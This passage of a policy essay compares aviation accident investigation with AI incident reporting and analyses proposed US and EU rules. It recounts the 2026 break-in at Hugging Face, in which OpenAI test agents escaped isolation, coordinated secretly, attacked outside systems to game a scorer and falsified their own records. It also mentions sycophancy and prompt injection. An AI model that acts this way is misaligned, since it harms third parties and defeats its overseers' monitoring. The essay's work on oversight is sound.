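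The longer list includes no organisational causes, which is a real weakness for the view that findings last. Ezell and colleagues write that causes run in a chain from organisational practices to individual errors, yet their list starts at training. The evidence they want developers to keep is also technical: activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. An investigator who worked only from this list could explain the Grok incident as a badly written system prompt and never ask who had approved it. They say their categories are not exhaustive, and a board could simply add the missing level.

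Sidhu and colleagues already include one box for organisational context and another for gaps in governance or policy. They also want developers to preserve records of oversight structures, approval procedures and design changes made after release, so that investigators can tell whether a management decision contributed to the failure.

### Whether the slow level is slow

The main objection is that AI companies also change their methods and organisation quickly. Boeing has built airliners for generations, whereas a leading AI developer may change its training, safety policy and senior staff within a year. If so, a report on the developer would be nearly as out of date as a report on the model.

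The objection is strongest against findings about training. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o problem on a particular combination of changes that it may never use again. Sidhu and colleagues warn more generally about classifying incidents by technology, since a scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Ezell and colleagues expect the most common factors to change and some to become obsolete. The part of a finding that depends on people survives. Users liked flattery in 2023 and presumably still will, so a finding about learning from their approval should hold for as long as developers train on that approval.

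The objection applies only partly to findings about an agent's environment. Companies can patch a known vulnerability quickly, as Microsoft did, and they keep giving agents new tools, so older descriptions of the environment become incomplete. But a new tool usually adds a way for hostile text to reach the model without removing the old ones.

How long a finding about the developer stays true depends on its subject. Staffing can change in a month, and a company that has just had a public failure has good reason to rewrite its procedures. Uber had begun to overhaul its safety management well before the NTSB criticised it, so even the organisational findings about Uber were partly out of date on publication. Incentives are harder to change. A company that loses customers when it releases late will be under the same pressure with its next model, and so will its competitors. However, the best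 evidence that organisational faults persist comes from the FAA, a government agency with a settled structure, and may not apply to young companies. The estimate of two to five years could easily be too long for them.

A finding can also last because it is vague. "Inadequate safety culture" will probably be true of some company at any given time, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The ADS-B In recommendation is better because it has lasted while specifying which aircraft need which equipment. An AI equivalent might be a rule that no one can change a public chatbot's system prompt without a second person's approval. The rule isn't tied to a particular model, and an inspector could check compliance in an afternoon.

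Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each new version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding. Sidhu and colleagues would also have them record changes to oversight and operating procedures as they happen. With both records, an investigation board could check its draft shortly before publication and mark what the developer had since altered, rather than guess which findings still held. For now, this depends largely on the developer's goodwill because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, few rules require anyone to keep such records or hand them over.

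## The view that a board can publish in stages

A finding about one version of a model is useful for a few months, but a finding about the company that built it may hold for years, so a board gains little by delaying the first until the second is ready. Aviation investigators have long published in stages. They release the basic facts within weeks, ask for emergency changes as soon as they see a danger, and spend the remaining months on the cause. If an AI board worked the same way, only its final report would take one to two years. How much that would help depends on what the early documents can contain and whether anyone has to act on them.

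### What investigators can publish before they know the cause

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, sets the international rules for preliminary reports, which share data from the early part of an investigation. The investigating country has 30 days from the accident to send the report to the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Anything that directly affects safety must go sooner. Annex 13 does not require the country to publish the report, but the NTSB routinely publishes its own. The NTSB's report covers the flight, the wreckage, the recordings and the weather, but not the cause. NTSB staff issue it without a vote of the Board's members, so it avoids most of the reviews that delay a final report.

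Facts published without analysis can be valuable. The NTSB published its preliminary report on the Alaska Airlines door plug on 6 February 2024, 32 days after the accident, and disclosed in it that the four bolts had been missing. This was the most important fact for anyone responsible for another 737-9, although the FAA had already grounded the type and ordered inspections. The Board took another 504 days to explain how the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts.

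The preliminary report on the Uber crash in Tempe came out on 24 May 2018, 67 days after the crash. It described how the software kept changing its label for the pedestrian, how late it called for hard braking, and how Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. The final report adjusted the timings slightly and added that the software discarded its record of her path whenever the label changed. Uber's rivals therefore had most of the technical account eighteen months before the final report, and nearly seven months before Uber went back on the road. This makes Tempe a much weaker example of findings that came too late.

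Under Annex 13, the investigating country should publish its final report within twelve months if it can. Those twelve months include the 60 days that the other countries involved normally get to comment on a draft. If the country takes longer, it has to publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, covering its progress and any safety issues it has found. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian investigators published an interim report on 9 March 2020 and the final report in December 2022. An interim report can contain a good deal of evidence, but a country can also satisfy the rule by publishing a page to confirm that work continues.

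A yearly statement would be of little use to an AI board. At OpenAI's recent pace, the model under investigation would be several versions out of date after a year. The board would need to report progress every two or three months to keep up.

The urgent recommendation is the most powerful of the early products because it calls for action. Under Annex 13, investigators must recommend, at any stage of the investigation, whatever preventive action they consider "necessary to be taken promptly to enhance aviation safety", even if they don't know the cause and nobody has died. The NTSB's Board members approve each recommendation, but they can vote in writing instead of waiting for a public meeting.

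A country that receives a recommendation under Annex 13 then has 90 days to report what it has done, what it is considering, or why it will do nothing. US law also gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply in writing to every NTSB recommendation and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. Manufacturers and airlines don't have this duty and may ignore the Board, at the risk of bad publicity. The European Union's 2010 regulation on accident investigation is stricter and requires every addressee, including companies, to reply within 90 days. The investigators then have 60 days to tell the addressee whether they find the reply adequate.

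### The Washington collision, day by day

The NTSB used nearly all of these products after the midair collision of 29 January 2025.

| Date | Event | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | Preliminary report | 41 |
| 11 March 2025 | Two urgent recommendations to the FAA | 41 |
| 14 March 2025 | FAA announces permanent closure of the helicopter route near the airport | 44 |
| 30 July to 1 August 2025 | Public hearing | 182 to 184 |
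| 27 January 2026 | Board votes on findings, cause and recommendations | 363 |
| By 25 March 2026 | Final report available in full | 420 at most |

The preliminary report came out eleven days after the international target. It gave the helicopter's altitude as 278 feet when it struck the airliner, on a route with a 200-foot ceiling, but did not explain why the crew was too high.

The Board could see that the route was dangerous before it knew why the accident had happened. Helicopter Route 4 ran along the Potomac beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways, and an aircraft landing there could pass as little as 75 feet above a helicopter flying at the permitted height. The Board's staff also reviewed data on commercial flights from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically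 of each other. On 85 of those occasions, the gap was less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Most of this evidence existed before the accident, which is a large part of why the recommendations took six weeks and not a year.

The Board asked the FAA to ban helicopters from that stretch of the route whenever the runway was in use, and to find them another route. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted the recommendations the same day, and the FAA announced the permanent closure three days later. The FAA had already restricted helicopters near the airport two days after the collision, and the Board gave it a reason to make the halt permanent. An early recommendation can therefore settle whether to lift a halt long before anyone has established the cause.

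This success may not carry over to other recommendations. The FAA controlled the airspace, closing part of one route cost little, and Congress and the public were watching. The same Board has been asking for ADS-B In receivers for at least 18 years, and installing them would cost thousands of aircraft owners money. An urgent recommendation seems to work best when a single body can carry it out by shutting something down.

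The Board released more evidence at its hearing in July. Investigators had flown other Black Hawks of the same model and found that readings from the pressure altimeters, which the crew used to judge their height, differed from the true height by 80 to 130 feet. Army pilots were still flying those helicopters. The Board opened its docket of evidence at the same time, so engineers outside the investigation could examine the tests six months before the members voted.

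In its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), dated 25 March, the NTSB said the final report contained 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations, one finding fewer than the 75 Homendy gave at the time of the vote. According to the statement, NTSB staff had spent several weeks giving technical help to the House committees drafting the ALERT Act, and the Board, which had opposed the February draft, judged that the revised text would address its recommendations if agencies carried it out. The two urgent recommendations in March 2025 dealt with one dangerous route, and the other 50, ten months later, gave Congress material for a nationwide law.

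### The same dates applied to a model

If GPT-5 had failed on 7 August 2025, the day of its release, a board following the Washington timetable would have published a preliminary report and any urgent recommendations on 17 September, eight weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The hearing would have opened on 5 February 2026, after OpenAI had released both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The early products therefore fit, but only narrowly, since forty-one days is about a week less than the median time that a model leads the Epoch Capabilities Index. The six months or so that OpenAI now tends to keep a model in ChatGPT is a more useful comparison. A report at six weeks would reach people while they still had more than four months to use the model, but a hearing at six months would come at about the time of its removal.

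A harder problem is that an AI failure may have no obvious date. People near the Potomac knew that an accident had happened, and US rules require aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately. Damage done by an AI agent can go unnoticed for weeks, or be known to the developer but not the public. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in of July 2026 five days before OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were involved. A 30-day limit counted from the event would sometimes expire before a board had heard of it, so for AI the count would have to start when the developer notifies the board.

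The facts of an AI incident also need more explanation than missing bolts do. An engineer who reads that the bolts were missing knows what to check, but a log of an agent copying a password doesn't show whether the cause was its instructions, its training or a badly built test, so another developer may not know what to look for. An AI preliminary report would probably have to include the investigators' attempts to reproduce the failure on the same model with the same tools, which would require an early evidence hold.

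A preliminary report can also help attackers if it reveals a weakness that has not yet been repaired. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot before researchers described it publicly, and software companies generally expect researchers to wait for a fix. A board could send its urgent recommendation privately, allow a short period for repairs, and then publish both the recommendation and the reply.

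### Deadlines in AI law

Lawmakers have already set many deadlines for AI incidents, nearly all for notifying the government that one has occurred. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. A separate code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models.

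Four federal bills would go further. Two House bills, the *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would create national reporting duties. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act (summarised by ExecutiveGov) and the ROOT CAUSE Act (covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*) would each set up a board to investigate.

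| Law or bill | Deadline for notifying the government | Deadline for publishing findings | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | None | Law, but the high-risk rules have yet to take effect |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None; the company sends a final report to the EU within 60 days of resolving the incident | Voluntary, in use |
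| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | None for a single incident; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None for a single incident | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | None | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days; sooner if there is imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | None | Introduced; no reported vote |
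| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | None in the published summaries; voluntary near-miss reports | Public report after an investigation, with no date in the summaries | Introduced; no reported vote |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | None in the published summaries | None in the published summaries | Introduced 18 November 2026 |

The two SB 53 deadlines come from the statute's text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it. The third column is nearly empty. A developer in California could have to report a dangerous failure to the state within a day, but nobody would have to tell the public what went wrong in that case. The state's first annual summary, due in 2027, will combine incidents and omit names.

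The EU code comes closest to staged reporting. After its first notice, a company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, which suits the pace of model releases much better than an annual statement. But the company writes every report itself, without outside investigators, and sends it to the EU's AI Office with no duty to publish. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This limited requirement to preserve evidence is more than most of the American proposals contain.

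Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The bill's reporting duty is unusually wide. Developers would have to report a model that tries to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission, and they would have to report dangerous capabilities even if nobody had misused them. The duty also covers near misses in which only luck prevented harm, which neither the EU's definition nor California's includes. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers are covered, in regulations due within 180 days of enactment.

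The seven days start when the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that something reportable has happened. If the report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary has 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The developer must send supplements as more information emerges. All of this happens in private, and the bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. It also bars lawsuits and prosecutions against the developer from using the reports, and stops governments from using them to regulate the company, except to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty.

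Those protections resemble the ones that help the NTSB get candid evidence, and there is a good case for them. In exchange, however, the NTSB publishes what it learns. Moran's bill lets the Secretary issue subpoenas and open investigations, but only to check whether developers have complied with the reporting rules. It doesn't require anyone to establish why the model misbehaved or explain it to other developers, and it provides for no public findings or safety recommendations, urgent or otherwise.

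Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls. Only the second requires any harm. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports, make the rules and license outside auditors. The bill as introduced gives that official little power to find out more than the developer chooses to send.

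The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Suspension would be a much stronger measure than an NTSB recommendation, but the Secretary could use it much less often. The route beside the Potomac would have met that threshold only after the collision. The bill has no intermediate measure for a danger that calls for a change within days but doesn't justify shutting a model down.

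The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of these definitions. OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation, and the agent used a model that the company had not released. OpenAI might have relied on an exclusion in Moran's bill for some misbehaviour that developers deliberately draw out in tests. But the exclusion applies only if the behaviour is no guide to what the model would do in use, and it does not cover the separate duty to report dangerous hacking capabilities, so OpenAI would probably have had to report. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident has no exception for tests where a developer loses control of a model. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others.

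Slow notice delays early findings. If a developer takes the full 15 days that California allows and a board then takes 30 days to publish a preliminary report, the public learns the facts after 45 days, four days less than the median spell at the top of the index. With 72 hours' notice, the total falls to 33 days. Both figures leave out the time before the developer discovers the problem, which no deadline limits.

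### Two bills for an investigation board

Markey's bill is closer to the NTSB model. Its board would have five members, and SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* adds that the president would appoint them with Senate confirmation. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to report its findings and recommendations publicly after an investigation. It would examine near misses and regulatory failures as well as completed attacks, and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. SC Media presents the proposal as a response to AI models escaping their test environments and reaching live systems, and to the complaint that the companies concerned largely investigated themselves.

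The ROOT CAUSE Act would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. The board would look for root causes and recommend changes, but it could not regulate or decide liability. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, it would also have to publish its criteria for choosing cases and open each case by majority vote.

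That vote could make early publication difficult. NTSB teams leave within hours because nobody has to decide first whether a major air crash deserves attention. If members of a cyber board spent three weeks gathering information and arranging a vote, most of a 30-day reporting period would pass before the investigators started. The sponsors could avoid this by letting the chair open a case provisionally and having the members confirm it later.

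A board inside CISA may also be easier to close. The Cyber Safety Review Board was set up under a presidential order and sat within the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies. The board published only complete reports, so the public got nothing from the unfinished work. Even a short statement of facts after a month or two would have preserved some of its value. This practical argument for staged publication applies however fast models change. Congress would have to repeal a law to abolish either of the proposed boards, although a department could still leave one without enough staff.

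Both bills also concentrate on cybersecurity. The Hugging Face break-in would fall within their general subject, and EchoLeak probably would too if it had caused a major incident. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's unprompted talk of South Africa would not, because neither involved a break-in. A board with this remit would miss many failures that affect ordinary chatbot users, however quickly it published.

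Neither bill's published summaries mention urgent recommendations or any duty on companies to answer the board. Markey's board could presumably write to a developer during an investigation, since advice needs no special authority, but the developer could ignore the letter. Copying the NTSB's 90-day deadline for replies would not help much, because a company could release a new model before its answer was due and then reply that the old one was no longer its main product. Two weeks would be a more sensible limit, and the company should have to state whether its current model and the next one it plans to release have the same fault.

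### After the November elections

None of the four bills has become law. The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

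The FRONTIER Act has the most active sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July, with no later action by early September. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote it with the Republican Jay Obernolte, has since been revising it. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. On 19 November she published an outline under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. The 72 hours in the table come from the July version and may not be in the revised bill.

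Moran's party will be in the minority, but he co-chairs a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which plans to help write AI bills. Markey's party will run the Senate, so his board will have better prospects if he reintroduces it. The ROOT CAUSE Act came two weeks after the election and had little chance of passing before January. Its lead sponsor, the Texas Republican Morgan Luttrell, announced in 2025 that he would not seek re-election, so another member will have to take it over. It has a Democratic co-sponsor, Ritchie Torres of New York.

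Reintroduction gives the sponsors of either board an easy opportunity to add deadlines. They could require a preliminary report within 30 days of a developer's notice, a progress report each quarter and a final report after twelve months, and let the members issue an urgent recommendation at any point. Annex 13 already contains most of the wording. The main expense would be hiring enough investigators to meet the 30-day deadline while finishing older cases.

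## The view that small teams can investigate within weeks

A rapid-response team would cost less than a board with enough staff to meet a 30-day deadline. A few specialists would start work within days of an incident and publish within weeks. Their reports could include some analysis because they would answer far fewer questions than a board's.

In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, similarly suggested that narrow first investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner than a full inquiry, which it expected to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Within days it had a chance to carry one out. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and published 91 pages on it 44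 days after the break-in ended.

### How a rapid-response team works

The team has to exist before the incident, as the NTSB's go teams do. A team for AI incidents would need at least a security engineer, someone used to reading agents' logs, and someone who knows how developers train models.

A small team also needs published criteria for choosing cases, because it can't take them all. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. At four weeks each, one team investigating them one after another would need more than three years. Sensible criteria might be harm to somebody outside the company, loss of control over a system, or a fault that other models on sale may share. Publishing the criteria in advance will make it harder for a developer to steer the team away from an embarrassing case.

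Arranging access can take longer than the investigation itself. A standing agreement or a law can settle beforehand which records the developer hands over and how soon, and who may remove confidential details from the report and on what grounds. Otherwise, lawyers have to negotiate these terms when the investigation should be starting.

For a small team to finish within weeks, its question has to be narrow. In that time, it can probably establish from logs what a group of agents did and what reasons they recorded. Finding out why training produced such agents may require retraining a model without some of its data, which is a research project. A narrow question also keeps the report short, so it needs fewer reviewers than the NTSB's final reports.

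### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
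| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity in a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
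| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and starts to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 to 25 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and locks away its weights |
| 28 July | Hugging Face's technical account is public |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with METR and Redwood |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the incident at the Black Hat security conference |
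| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that its staff had found stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them while dealing with its own break-in.

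Hugging Face was the quickest to explain what had happened, publishing its account 15 days after the break-in ended. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the account "extremely detailed". But Hugging Face could see only its own systems. OpenAI held the records of what the agents had written while they planned and carried out the attack, and Hugging Face had no access to them.

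The outside investigators published 28 days after they and OpenAI agreed on terms. Of the 44 days in total, seven passed before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and another nine passed before the agreement. Faster investigators could not have shortened the first seven days, but a standing agreement would have saved most of the nine.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

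OpenAI also chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators saw were from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded from the investigation how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair.

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but the investigators made three visits of about two days each because the first set of records was inadequate.

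| Visit | Main records available | Draft sent to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 285; the full set of messages came late on the last day | 1 August, revised 2 August |
| 5 to 6 August | The same 285 transcripts and about 1.2 million message entries | 7 August |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the same message entries | 19 August |

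A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI had picked the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss agents whose part in it was less obvious.

To check how complete the set was, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent and tried to find each sender. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and traced 25%, which implied that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity after allowing for missed matches. It then supplied a larger set, based on a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. In a fresh sample of 100 messages,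 the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and another six to an agent in the larger set. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

This check may be the most useful part of the method. It takes little work and doesn't require investigators to trust the developer's choice of records. The result also gave OpenAI a reason to hand over more. The investigators had offered to publish with the smaller set if they could say how incomplete it was, and a company would probably not want them to report that it had shown them only a third of the evidence.

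Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing and raised the limit on the investigators' use of the model tenfold between the first visit and the last. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked some of it by hand but say they had to rely on it heavily.

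The investigators report that using AI agents caused problems. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have made bad behaviour look more innocent. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They also say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without it.

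The investigators also could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research system, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents had communicated in places the message records did not cover. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, who they say were forthcoming.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private draft, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model and how much computing power the agents had. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

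### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, used the main message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking for the test.

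The most surprising finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for information that might help them fool an automatic scorer. In July, Fortune (2026) had described them as looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI had said much the same. The transcripts showed that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and as far as the investigators could tell, an agent could have got full marks just by submitting the answer.

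GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Ninety-seven mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. When the model picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions for 30%. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely and warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, so the exact split deserves little weight.

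The test contributed to the problem. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into by the route the agents had to use. Agents given one of these unintentionally impossible tasks were usually the first to look for ways to cheat, and some had enough computing power to keep trying for days.

At least 20% of the agents in the final set showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. All the cases the investigators found were obvious trials, and the stated aim was to deceive the scorer. Still, human investigators later had to rely on these same records.

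Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One decided not to take part, and another avoided its most damaging options but continued with the rest. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

Of the four levels of cause described earlier, nearly all of this concerns the model version and the test environment. The findings about the research model had little practical use by the time they came out, since OpenAI had already locked it away and had never planned to release it. The findings about the test were more useful, because any developer that runs similar tests can look for impossible tasks and for services that let supposedly isolated agents communicate.

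### What OpenAI published the same day

OpenAI's own report covers a much longer period, starting in the spring, and its most valuable part is the list of warnings the company missed. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with that admission. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages when staff dealt with the compromised server on 5 July. It does not explain why the 27 June findings had not reached them, and it says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

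OpenAI also reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine this damage. The company promises to isolate its tests more strictly, monitor agents' reasoning more closely, change its training, and set a clearer procedure for stopping tests. It claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

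No independent party has confirmed that claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired those advisers for its own response, partly to assist its lawyers.

The two documents also explain the attack differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to solve their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful datasets and solutions. That is true, but it leaves out the emphasis on fooling the scorer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents either. Wijk and colleagues describe them in general terms. The instructions told each agent to use one specific weakness and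 said it would fail if it used anything else.

Someone who read only OpenAI's 37 pages would therefore misjudge the motive, and the investigators' 91 pages contain almost nothing about the company's mistakes. The two cover different subjects because of the agreement of 29 July.

### Who set the terms

Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, objected that OpenAI had set the terms. Some blamed the company rather than the researchers, saying it had insisted on very restrictive conditions and then taken credit for inviting an independent investigation. They wanted OpenAI to offer a neutral body the kind of access the NTSB has and full control over the text, and suggested that lawmakers should force companies to accept this after sufficiently serious incidents.

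The investigators reply in part that they disclosed the arrangement, including its scope, exclusions and redaction rules. They took no payment beyond the free computing. They call OpenAI's openness with staff and data an excellent precedent.

METR depends on good relations with the companies it studies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

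The investigators' conclusions suggest that OpenAI did not dictate the content, since they contradicted the company's early explanation and included the finding that some of its agents had falsified their own records. The critics have a stronger case on scope. The dates and exclusions OpenAI set kept the investigators from examining the decisions it was most likely to be blamed for, such as letting the test continue on 27 June and restarting the tests on 7 July. An NTSB investigator would have asked about those decisions from the start.

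The end date also meant that the outside investigators had no mandate to examine the episode most relevant to the coming release. On 19 July, six days after the period in scope, agents running on a different internal model regained control of part of OpenAI's own systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training.

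### What each report could have influenced

GPT-6 Astra began to roll out on 3 September, eight days after the two reports were published. The table compares the date of each publication, real or hypothetical, with the start of that rollout and with the end of the break-in on 13 July.

| Publication | Date | Days after the break-in | Relative to Astra's rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's technical account | 28 July 2026 | 15 | 37 days before |
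| OpenAI's conference talk | 5 August 2026 | 23 | 29 days before |
| Preliminary report after 30 days (hypothetical) | 12 August 2026 | 30 | 22 days before |
| Reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood | 26 August 2026 | 44 | 8 days before |
| Final report after 12 months (hypothetical) | July 2027 | 365 | 10 months after |
| Final report after 22 months (hypothetical) | May 2028 | 670 | 20 months after |

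None of these could have helped contain the incident, because OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and had shut down the main model by 25 July, before any outsider had seen the records.

A preliminary report on 12 August would have given customers, officials and other developers three weeks to question OpenAI about Astra. It could have listed the models involved, the sequence of events and the approximate number of agents, but it would have been thin. OpenAI told the investigators that day that their transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they did not discover the falsified records until their third visit. If the 30 days had run from OpenAI's public disclosure instead, the report would have been due on 20 August, after that visit and two weeks before the rollout.

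The report was published on 26 August, when the release was still undecided. Axios wrote that day that OpenAI was delaying Astra while it re-evaluated its safety practices. OpenAI had received the investigators' first draft on 1 August, 33 days before the rollout, and says their work informed its own analysis. Publication mattered more to everyone else, who had only eight days before the rollout. That is very little time for a large customer to change its plans, let alone for a government to act. The published findings also could not show whether Astra had the same tendencies, because the investigators had not studied how training had produced the behaviour.

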